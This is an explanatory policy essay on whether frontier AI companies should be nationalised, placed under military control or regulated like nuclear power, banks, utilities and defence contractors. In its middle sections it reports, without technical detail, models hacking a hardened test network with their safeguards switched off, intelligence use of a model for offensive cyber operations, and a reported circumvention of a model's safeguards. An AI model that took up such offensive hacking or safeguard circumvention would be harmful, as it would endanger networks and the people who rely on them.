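# Should strategically important AI industries be nationalised or regulated like other critical industries?

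## What are the two options, and what lies between them?

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments buy these systems, set some rules for them and increasingly run them on military and intelligence networks. One option is for the state to take over development, most likely with its armed forces in charge. The other is to leave the companies in private hands and supervise them the way governments supervise banks, nuclear power stations and arms makers.

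The question is older than today's AI systems. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, asked when the state "would and should" step into AI research, and which legal and other tools it could use to close off that research and control the companies. Whether the state would step in and whether it should are separate questions, since a takeover might be likely and still be a mistake. Dafoe expected economic arguments to matter most until AI gave a strategic military benefit, after which international security concerns would probably outweigh them. This was speculation, since researchers still published most basic AI work openly at the time.

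Nationalisation became a live political issue in 2026. In The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the analyst Paul Triolo writes that a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of its models brought the question to public attention. Anthropic then withheld a model called Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability. By June, President Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman were all discussing public stakes in AI companies, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public...*. Commentators have since argued for and against government control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the idea as the latest in a long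 series of calls to manage powerful technology centrally, while Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the state to take over if investors withdraw.

### The layers of the industry

A state that wanted to take over "the AI industry" would first have to decide which part. *The AI Supply Chain*, by the economists Gambacorta and Shreeti, divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products rest) and applications. For questions of control, it helps to divide the model layer further into frontier AI developers and model weights. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and they have staff, contracts and shareholders. Model weights are the numbers learned in training,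 stored as a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear technology because copies of them can spread around the world within hours.

Ownership is most concentrated in the lower layers of the AI industry, chips and data centres. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the computing power in the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. More companies compete to develop models, and the leaders change often. By the OECD's count, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some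 price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically holds such a position for only a few months. A government that bought one leading developer could therefore soon find that it no longer led, whereas control of chips or data centres would give a government power over all the developers that need them.

The layers also have different owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. If the US government nationalised Anthropic, it would get the weights, the research and the rental agreements, but most of the machines would still belong to the cloud companies. Google DeepMind presents the reverse problem, because its parent company owns a very large number of chips and uses many of them for other things.

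A state can nationalise some layers of the AI industry and not others. In September 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence bought a chip factory in Newton Aycliffe, County Durham, from the American company Coherent for a reported £20 million, according to Computing's *UK government acquires semiconductor factory to secure military supply*. Defence Secretary John Healey (2024) told Parliament that it was the only secure site in the country able to make gallium arsenide semiconductors, which are used in fighter jets. The plant is small and does not make AI chips, but the purchase shows a government nationalising the one link it could not do without, and not the rest of the supply chain.

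Control of one layer can also steer another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and private companies, which would get the most advanced chips first. Private developers would not be banned from training large models, but they would join the partnership to get those chips. Licensed companies could buy the chips once the partnership had trained its model. The paper concedes that this would cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and that the result would be more bureaucratic than a market.

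### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

The two options are easier to compare by asking four questions about each: who owns the company or asset, who decides on release and use, who does the daily work, and who pays.

Under *nationalisation*, the state takes ownership and gains the right to decide everything that contracts and laws have not already settled. Decisions on release and use therefore fall to the state by default, though it can delegate them to a board or a civilian agency. The same engineers may carry on with much the same daily work. The public pays any compensation to the old shareholders, then any running costs that sales do not cover. These costs could be large. The five biggest US technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to the OECD, and are forecast to make $660 billion in 2026. Not all of that is for frontier models, but it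 indicates the scale of spending in the industry.

A *military-led project* is AI development that a defence or intelligence organisation directs, regardless of who owns the assets. The staff may be public employees or contractors, the data centres may belong to the state or to a company such as Amazon, and the defence or intelligence budget would normally cover the cost. The best-known version is Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government-led push to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Barnett and Scher (2025) draw on it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the scenario they call a US National Project. Such a project would not require literal nationalisation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government could control a single effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without buying the companies, though in practice the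 result might look much the same as nationalisation.

*Critical-industry regulation* means rules, licences, inspections and security duties for private firms whose failure or misuse would harm the whole country. Shareholders still own the company, and its managers decide what to release, within limits that a regulator sets and can enforce by refusing permission. Investors and customers pay for the company's work, including most of the cost of compliance. A regulator can block a dangerous model but, unlike an owner, has no general power to tell the company what to build.

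These options do not cover every position. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, reject both a national project and today's light regulation as unacceptably dangerous. They want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development internationally, and eventually to use them.

### Ownership and military command are separate matters

Nationalisation and militarisation are separate choices, since a state can own an industry without putting the military in charge, and the military can direct work at companies the state does not own. People often conflate the two, partly because the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, was both a government and a military project. Each of the four combinations of state or private ownership with military or civilian control either exists somewhere or has been seriously proposed.

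| Owner | Who directs the work or its use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Civilian government | Proposed US public AI industry, from chips to applications |
| Public | Military | Britain's Newton Aycliffe chip factory |
| Private | Military customer, by contract | Commercial AI models on US classified networks |
| Private | The company, under a civilian regulator | Privately owned US nuclear power stations |

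The public, civilian case is the least developed in AI, because nobody has built it at the frontier. The closest example is a plan published in September 2024 by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. As Lockwood (2024) summarises it in *A critique of the call for public AI*, the US government would build its own chips, data centres and applications to compete with private industry, and would regulate private firms much as it regulates public utilities. Lockwood thinks the plan is full of gaps. It is still useful here because it combines public ownership with regulation, and the state would start a new company alongside the private ones without seizing anything.

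Private ownership under military contract already has many examples. In May 2026 the US War Department, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the eight were already on contract and that others were still settling details. The companies keep their shareholders and civilian customers, while the military gains a say over how the models work inside its own networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how far that say should reach.

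The US government has applied two of these arrangements to nuclear technology at once. It developed the technology and has never let a private company make nuclear weapons, but it lets private firms work with nuclear technology under strict rules. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* generalises from cases like this one. It argues that governments have asserted authority over the national-security applications of every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that changed the balance of state power, and that they wanted to control those applications but did not need to own the underlying science. This claim is narrower than it looks, because armed forces nearly always set the terms for their own weapons. It offers little guidance on who should govern a chatbot that a hospital uses, or who decides on release when the hospital and the army use the same model.

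### Soft nationalisation

AI governance researchers use the term *soft nationalisation* for the wide middle ground between state ownership and ordinary regulation. Here the state gains control over a private firm's decisions through rules, contracts, access rights or part ownership, without owning it outright. Researchers proposed the term in 2024 to forecast how the US government would behave, without recommending it.

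They describe a set of policy levers, each of which can be applied lightly or heavily. Oversight might begin with reports to an agency, go on to inspections and end with government officials permanently stationed inside the company. For training runs, the government could ask for notification, then require advance approval, then a renewable licence, and in an extreme case impose a ban. Control over customers could start with a duty to check who they are and end with a government agency as the sole distributor. Officials would apply a few of these levers, see whether that met their security concerns, and tighten control if it did not. Once government appointees run the company, or whole research teams are moved into a federal agency, there is almost no difference between regulation and nationalisation.

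This is more likely than a single consolidated project for three reasons. First, American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and merging all the developers would remove rivals, incentives and a variety of technical approaches. Second, several leading developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose other products depend on the same models, so forcibly separating the developers would hurt shareholders badly and bring years of litigation. Third, if a government mainly wants secure weights, early warning of dangerous capabilities and reliable access for its own agencies, it can get all of these by cheaper means and would keep full nationalisation as a last resort.

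Sceptics answer that this reasoning treats AI as a normal technology. A government that believed superintelligence was close and might decide who dominates the world would not let share prices or lawsuits stop it. Defenders of the forecast reply that even a frightened government wants only certain kinds of control, such as over cyberweapons or China's access, and gains little from also owning the customer-service business. They add that political systems move slowly enough that governments would try lighter measures first.

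The sceptics seem right that the obstacles depend on how alarmed the government is, and the practical argument doesn't apply equally to every company. It fits Google and Meta well, because a state would have to separate their AI work from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no larger parent company, so a state could buy or seize either one whole. The argument from need holds up best, because it assumes only that the state could get most of what it wants without a takeover, even if a takeover would be easy.

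### Who decides when a model goes out

Triolo's June 2026 article in The Cairo Review takes that argument further and sets ownership almost entirely aside. In his view, the word "nationalisation" obscures the more precise questions of who has custody of a powerful model, who may release it, who gets access, and who has the final say when these parties disagree. Formal seizure of a company is only the extreme end of the range of possible arrangements.

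His main example is Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for general use. The US government temporarily restricted access to it, believing that someone had found a way round its safeguards. Press reports suggested that Amazon Web Services, which runs cloud data centres, had alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic maintained that the issue was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Many details are still classified or disputed, so the episode is poor evidence on whether the government was right, but it is better evidence for Triolo's point about authority. Anthropic owned the model throughout and had judged it ready for release, yet a cloud provider, intelligence agencies and White House officials all appear to have influenced what happened, with no settled procedure for resolving the disagreement.

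He expects the American government to tighten its control of AI in three stages. The first is visibility, through reporting, testing and security requirements. The second is conditional permission, with government approval for certain releases and limits on who may use the riskiest capabilities. The third is operational integration, with classified development work, secure facilities and government priority over chips and power. In mid-2026 the United States was still near the start of this process. An executive order that June rejected licensing and set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model 30 days before release. However, several AI executives reportedly thought officials already expected early access.

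China shows how much a state can control AI companies without owning them. Triolo uses the term "state steering" to describe how Beijing can direct private AI companies through Communist Party channels, data rules, model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute. Compute is scarce in China, whose companies own just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Because the government can already steer AI companies, it has little reason to seize one, and a nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind. Triolo concludes that China may be further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to having its AI companies do what the state wants.

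He thinks the United States will most likely end up treating AI somewhat like the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. He thinks four things could push the government further: a model crossing a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learning too late about a major advance, the armed forces coming to depend on frontier models, or a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

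## What makes an industry strategic, and is military usefulness enough?

People who want the state to take over AI often start from its military value. Armed forces need AI, they reason, so the state should control it. But armies also need bread, boots and machine guns, and governments buy those from ordinary suppliers without any president or prime minister giving them much thought. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, set out to explain which goods and technologies do need attention from the top of the state. Their answer is those that a country would handle badly if it left the decisions to individual firms and individual military services. They express it as a formula:

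Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × "nationalization"

Importance means usefulness to the economy or the military. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person deciding. For example, a firm that invents a basic technology captures only part of the benefit, so it invests less than would be best for the country. The third term, "nationalisation", means how far the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals. The name is misleading because the term has nothing to do with state ownership, and "rivalry" would be clearer.

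Ding and Dafoe multiply the three terms, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. They treat each term as a matter of degree but illustrate the idea with ones and zeros.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel since the 1990s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ITER, the 35-nation fusion experiment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ozone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aircraft engines since 1945 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
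| Integrated circuits since 1980 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every industrial economy needs steel, but steelmaking technology became standard and spread easily, so markets now supply steel well enough. Hardly anyone could duplicate ITER, the international fusion project, but all the countries involved will get its results. A brewing technique that competitors found hard to copy would not be strategic, because beer does not affect the balance of power.

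As the ozone row shows, harm that falls equally on every country scores zero for rivalry, so an AI accident that damaged the whole world would not count as strategic, however severe. Ding and Dafoe accept that governments may have other good reasons to attend to such harms. Their formula covers only one reason for state involvement, competition between nations, while some of the strongest arguments for public control of AI rest on safety.

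### Three ways that leaving it to others goes wrong

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics.

The *cumulative* logic applies where early leaders build up advantages that newcomers struggle to match. Aircraft engines are the standard example. They are expensive to develop and their makers learn by making them, so China's defence firms still trailed the leaders in 2021 despite government support. Stealth fighters are also hard to copy because whole organisations hold much of the knowledge needed to build them, and a rival cannot get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. Private investors tend to underinvest in such industries because the returns are slow and risky.

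Under the *infrastructure* logic, a technology benefits so many users that no single firm or military service can collect the full reward for developing it. Between 1850 and 1890, American railroads let workers move, factories grow and fresh food travel, but the railroad companies captured only part of those gains. Military services can be as short-sighted as firms. The German navy began working on radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to intercept them.

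The *dependency* logic concerns essential goods that have few suppliers and few substitutes. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and in the First World War the British blockade cut off the supply. A firm that imports such goods considers its own costs but not whether the country can go on fighting. Depending on a domestic supplier can also be risky. In November 1988 the American company Avtex announced it was closing, and the armed forces discovered that nobody else made a rayon fibre they needed for missiles and rockets. Certifying another source would have taken longer than the remaining stock would last.

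A decision can ease one of these problems and worsen another. When Winston Churchill considered moving the British navy from coal to oil, the change promised faster ships with a longer range. But Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from far away.

### Important weapons that are not strategic

Ding and Dafoe argue against the common habit of treating "strategic" as meaning "militarily useful". American export controls largely follow this definition, as did the Pentagon's lists of critical technologies around 1990. Their counterexample is the M240 machine gun. Infantry platoons depend on it, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so it scores high on importance and close to zero on externality. They put various types of missile in the same group.

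More surprisingly, they suggest in a footnote that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states have already taken responsibility for all the consequences. The point is brief and hedged, but it clarifies that a high score means something important is still going wrong because nobody with the right incentives is in charge. The score does not measure destructive power. By that standard, privately built AI could be more strategic than the atomic bomb because states do not yet control it.

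Labelling industries wrongly can do harm. In 1986 the United States negotiated limits on imports of machine tools as a whole, including standard models that many countries made. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan. The US Commerce Department also alarmed Washington by reporting a trade deficit in "high-tech industries", a category that included cash registers and weighing scales. When analysts counted high-tech products instead, a $17 billion deficit for 1985–88 became a $3.5 billion surplus.

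Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that these cases illustrate the theory without proving it. Too many other things affected American wealth and power in those years to isolate the effect of better labels. The formula also has no units and no cut-off, so two analysts can agree on it and still disagree about a particular technology.

### How useful is AI to armed forces and spies now?

AI's importance is no longer in serious doubt in at least one field, hacking. The best public evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had three OpenAI models try to break into it without human help. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no weak route for the models to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design.

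*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but was slower and cost more than twice as much. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Progress has been fast. The first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

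The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. For military purposes, the lack of a security team matters most, because an intelligence agency would want the safeguards off anyway. The security company Irregular found a similar jump when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top "elite" tier.

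Intelligence agencies already seem to be using this ability. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a further claim that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The fullest account, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It cites current and former officials who described tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

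Senior NSA officials also argued that Mythos is useful for defence, because without it they would find it far harder to detect and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. A US official said the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). These claims rest on officials' descriptions of secret work, so outsiders cannot tell how well the model performs against a live target.

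Evidence from other military fields is thinner. Sanger and colleagues report that American defence and intelligence agencies have spent billions on AI, partly to develop weapons that need less human control. AI is also central to Golden Dome, the president's planned space-based missile shield, which many experts consider fanciful. This spending is good evidence of what officials hope for but little evidence of what the weapons can do.

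Rivalry between nations is easier to observe. In September the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

### Which parts of AI are strategic?

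In 2021 Ding and Dafoe found all three logics in AI and thought infrastructure mattered most. They compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology whose benefits spread widely and take decades to arrive, so private investors collect only some of them. They thought dependency was getting too much attention. Their theory predates today's frontier models, so applying it to these models extends their work. The answer differs between layers of the industry.

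*Chips* score high under every logic, as Ding and Dafoe said of integrated circuits in general. Few companies can afford to make the best ones, a wide range of industries benefits from them, and a few factories supply both armies and civilians. Dependency is the most pressing logic for AI, since an army that relies on AI has to keep buying chips. China depends on American firms, which had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Blocking sales to China may slow its armed forces, but it also shifts revenue to European and Japanese competitors and so weakens the American lead.

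*Frontier models* are a harder case. Their enormous training costs suggest a strong cumulative advantage, yet the leaders do not stay ahead for long. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, in July 2026 two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even a lead of a few months can matter a lot in hacking, because whoever finds a flaw first can use it or fix it before others know about it.

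If automated hacking becomes cheap and common, the theory would, oddly, treat it much like the machine gun, as having great military importance but no national advantage left to protect. It would still endanger everyone's networks. Defence would also still have an infrastructure problem, because a company that secures its systems bears the full cost while also protecting its customers and suppliers.

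The government already visibly depends on frontier models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one interruption in June. In mid-July the Air Force told military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for now. A former senior official told Sanger and colleagues that shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Anthropic's limits on military use had started the quarrel, but the government ordered these cut-offs. Public ownership would stop a company from refusing a military customer, but it would not stop one part of the government from cutting off another.

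The infrastructure logic applies most directly to the *spread of AI* through the economy and the armed forces, and owning a developer would do little to speed that up. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon's weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variants, so it created a common one, Ada. Commercial software was advancing much faster, and the new standard kept the military apart from it. One official in the Defense Secretary's office later admitted that adopting almost any existing language would have worked better. A military AI project cut off from commercial work could repeat the mistake. *Engines of power*, a later paper by Ding and Dafoe, also compares AI with electricity and criticises research that treats AI as a narrow advance like nuclear weapons.

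### Is AI more like the bomb or like oil?

The nuclear comparison is nonetheless popular, and it points towards state control. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University's press, takes it furthest. It considers a future in which AGI is a weapon beyond any nuclear precedent, and calls on military leaders to treat the competition as a contest over the future of civilisation. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes more concretely how states managed nuclear weapons. They set up systems to govern the weapons' design, production, testing and use, and added early-warning networks, arms-control treaties and export controls.

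If AI is like a nuclear weapon, the state should at least hold the most dangerous model weights itself. It would not have to own the whole industry. The United States kept nuclear weapons in public hands but let private companies run reactors. Many of the measures that *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* lists, such as treaties and export controls, can also apply to private companies as well as public ones.

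Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison between AI chips and nuclear weapons. He argues that huge numbers of people use Nvidia's chips and that he would recommend them to his own family, which nobody would do with an atomic bomb. Nvidia would lose sales if governments treated its chips like weapons material, so Huang has a commercial interest in this argument. He is right that the civilian market makes a state monopoly far more costly for AI than it was for warheads, but a widely used technology can still be dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra is a commercial product, and with its safeguards off it broke into a hardened network for the price of a hotel room.

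In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) think oil is the better comparison for both chips and AI, because private companies dominate the business, states compete over it and the supply chains are vulnerable. Ding and Dafoe call oil the prototypical strategic asset because all three logics apply to it strongly. Russell and McGravey want the United States to secure its access to chips and to influence how AI develops. A government can pursue both aims through alliances, purchasing and rules while leaving the companies in private hands.

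The history of oil does not rule out state ownership, however. In 1914 the British government bought a controlling stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure fuel for the navy's new oil-burning ships, and many oil-producing countries later nationalised their fields. The comparison also fits chips better than models. An army must replace the oil it burns and keep replacing and adding chips, whereas a thief can use one stolen copy of a model's weights indefinitely. The main problem for chips is therefore reliable supply, and the case for state custody is strongest for the weights of a few dangerous models, where the nuclear comparison is most persuasive.

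### From the label to a policy

Ding and Dafoe warn against going straight from calling an asset strategic to adopting an industrial policy for it. Governments fail, as markets do. Their projects run over budget, companies lobby for favours, and public money can crowd out private investment. These failures can do more harm than the problem the government set out to solve.

Countries have also solved the same kind of problem in very different ways. When Avtex threatened to close, American government and aerospace officials negotiated a deal to keep it open. Germany replaced its lost Chilean nitrates with synthetic nitrogen, without which it might have lost the war much earlier. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated production of gallium arsenide, which American missile guidance and radar needed. Britain bought the Newton Aycliffe factory in 2024 because it was concerned about its own supply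 of semiconductors made from that material. Radar required no change of ownership, because Britain's advantage over Germany came from joining its radar and fighters in a single air-defence system.

Anyone who argues for nationalising a strategic industry must therefore show that state ownership would correct the particular externality and that lighter measures would not. The case for ownership is strongest where a company can withhold something the state cannot replace, or where no outside rule can keep a dangerous model secure. It is weak where the state mainly lacks information. For example, the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency was seeking that access through a voluntary testing programme, which does not change who owns the companies.

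Neither approach would solve the whole problem. That same month the administration told leading developers that it would review new models to check that they could not help people make biological weapons or break into classified systems and nuclear command networks. Sanger and colleagues report that the review exempts open models. Nationalising OpenAI or Anthropic would not close that gap, because anyone could still download a Chinese model with similar abilities.

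## How are other critical industries regulated, and how much of this applies to AI today?

Americans who want strict rules for private AI developers can borrow from four established systems: the regulation of nuclear power, banking, public utilities and defence contracting. These systems have so little in common that a proposal to regulate AI "like other critical industries" is vague unless it says which one. For example, an electricity company must sell to everyone in its area, while a missile maker's managers can go to prison for selling to an unauthorised customer.

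### Nuclear power: permission before operation

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a private company may own a reactor but needs a federal licence to build and run it. To apply, the company gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis that covers the design, site, possible accidents and emergency plans. NRC engineers question the company, often for years. A separate committee of experts reviews the main safety issues, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. The burden of proof is on the company, which has to show that the plant is safe enough.

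Supervision continues once the plant is running. The NRC stations inspectors at each site, normally at least two, and rotates them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the company. It can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or revoke the licence. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. Companies must also carry insurance and pay into a shared fund for accident victims, under a 1957 law that caps their total liability.

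The AI equivalent would be a licence before a large training run or a release, with government inspectors permanently stationed inside the company. Inspection would transfer fairly well, because inspectors could see models that the public cannot. Licensing would be harder to copy, because it requires a test that applicants can pass or fail. Reactor engineers can estimate how often a core would suffer serious damage, and the NRC's benchmark is once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the industry has no agreed scale even for the severity of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards.

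Nuclear licensing is also slow compared with AI development. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about three and a half years to review a small reactor design from the company NuScale, and several generations of AI models appear in that time. A shutdown order works on a reactor because the reactor stays in one place, but revoking an AI developer's licence does not remove copies of a model whose weights have already been published.

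### Banking: supervision with a takeover at the end

An American bank needs a charter, and nearly always federal insurance, before it can take deposits from the public. Regulators then limit its risks mainly through capital rules, which make the bank fund part of its lending with shareholders' money so that the owners take the first losses. This equity must be at least 4.5% of the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are, plus a buffer. A bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

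At the largest banks, government examiners work on site all year, read internal documents and question managers. They give each bank a confidential rating. Regulators can fine a bank, remove its directors, or order it to fix a problem or give up a line of business.

A 1991 law also limits how long regulators can wait to close a failing bank. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets, they normally have 90 days to close it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then takes control from the shareholders and managers, keeps the accounts open, and sells the business or winds it up. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC ran it through a temporary bank and sold most of it to a competitor just over two weeks later. Banking regulation thus includes a brief nationalisation, with a trigger that Congress set in advance and a duty to return the business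 to private ownership.

A similar system for AI would let an agency step in when a developer ran out of money or lost control of its models. The agency would secure the weights, keep the service running for hospitals and the armed forces, and look for a buyer. The state could also carry out the rescue that Schneier and Sanders propose without owning the developer permanently.

Bank capital rules have no good counterpart in AI. Shareholders' money absorbs a bank's losses directly, but a large reserve doesn't make a developer less likely to release a model that helps a hacker. No agency can reverse a biological attack the way the FDIC can repay depositors in full. Having resident examiners also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that Fed supervisors had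 been too slow to force changes.

### Public utilities: a duty to serve

Utility rules usually start from a monopoly. A second set of power lines down every street would be wasteful, so a state commission gives one company the right to serve an area. In return, the company must serve every customer there on equal terms, at prices the commission approves. The commission works out how much the company may collect in a year:

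Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

A company with $10 billion invested and an allowed return of 9% can therefore collect $900 million on top of its costs. The commission can refuse a price rise, leave wasteful spending out of the calculation, fine the company, or order it to connect a customer.

Under utility rules, an AI company would have to sell to every lawful customer on equal terms, including competitors that build on its products, and a commission would approve its prices. These rules suit the concentrated cloud market better than the market for AI models, because a model would often be replaced before a price review lasting most of a year was finished.

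The duty to serve also conflicts with safety, because a utility normally cannot choose its customers the way Anthropic did with Mythos. The armed forces might like such a duty, though, because a company that had to accept every lawful customer would find it harder to refuse them.

### Defence contracting: control over who gets in

In the American defence industry, a company needs a facility clearance to handle classified material, and a government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns and finances the company. Senior managers undergo background checks, and the company signs a security agreement. Foreign owners may have to hand their voting rights to approved American citizens or accept limits on what they can see. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems operates under such an agreement.

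Export controls apply whether or not the work is classified. A company needs a State Department licence to export weapons and often needs a Commerce Department licence to export dual-use technology. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in an American office can also count as an export. A contractor that breaks the rules can lose its clearance and its contracts, and wilful breaches of the arms-export law carry up to 20 years in prison. In 2024 the missile maker RTX agreed to pay $200 million to settle export violations.

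Regulating AI like the defence industry would mean background checks on staff who can copy model weights, limits on foreign investors and a licence to send weights abroad. The Cairo Review predicts that American policy will end up close to this approach. These rules are well suited to preventing theft, but they offer little guidance on which products are safe for the public, because they were designed for products the public does not buy, such as missiles. Frontier AI developers sell the same model to the armed forces, companies and private individuals.

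AI companies also employ many foreign researchers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), warns that export controls on weights could lock out some of the people who would have to fix a dangerous model. The controls are also hard to enforce. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that export officials check serial numbers and visit storage sites, but a model that runs in the cloud has neither. Users sign up with an email address, can disguise their location, and can pass the model's answers to anyone.

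### What binds AI developers in December 2026

American law currently requires much less of AI developers than any of these four systems would. No statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, and no federal inspector has a legal right to be stationed at OpenAI or Google. The main binding rules come from the states.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the only one of three state frontier-AI laws that already applies. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models and to report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of the law requires what the big developers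 already say they do. The burden is therefore modest, but the law is still useful because a company can no longer quietly drop these practices when a competitor does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires such an audit. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

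All three laws rely more on public disclosure than on prior approval. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and notes that OpenAI once openly called for licensing.

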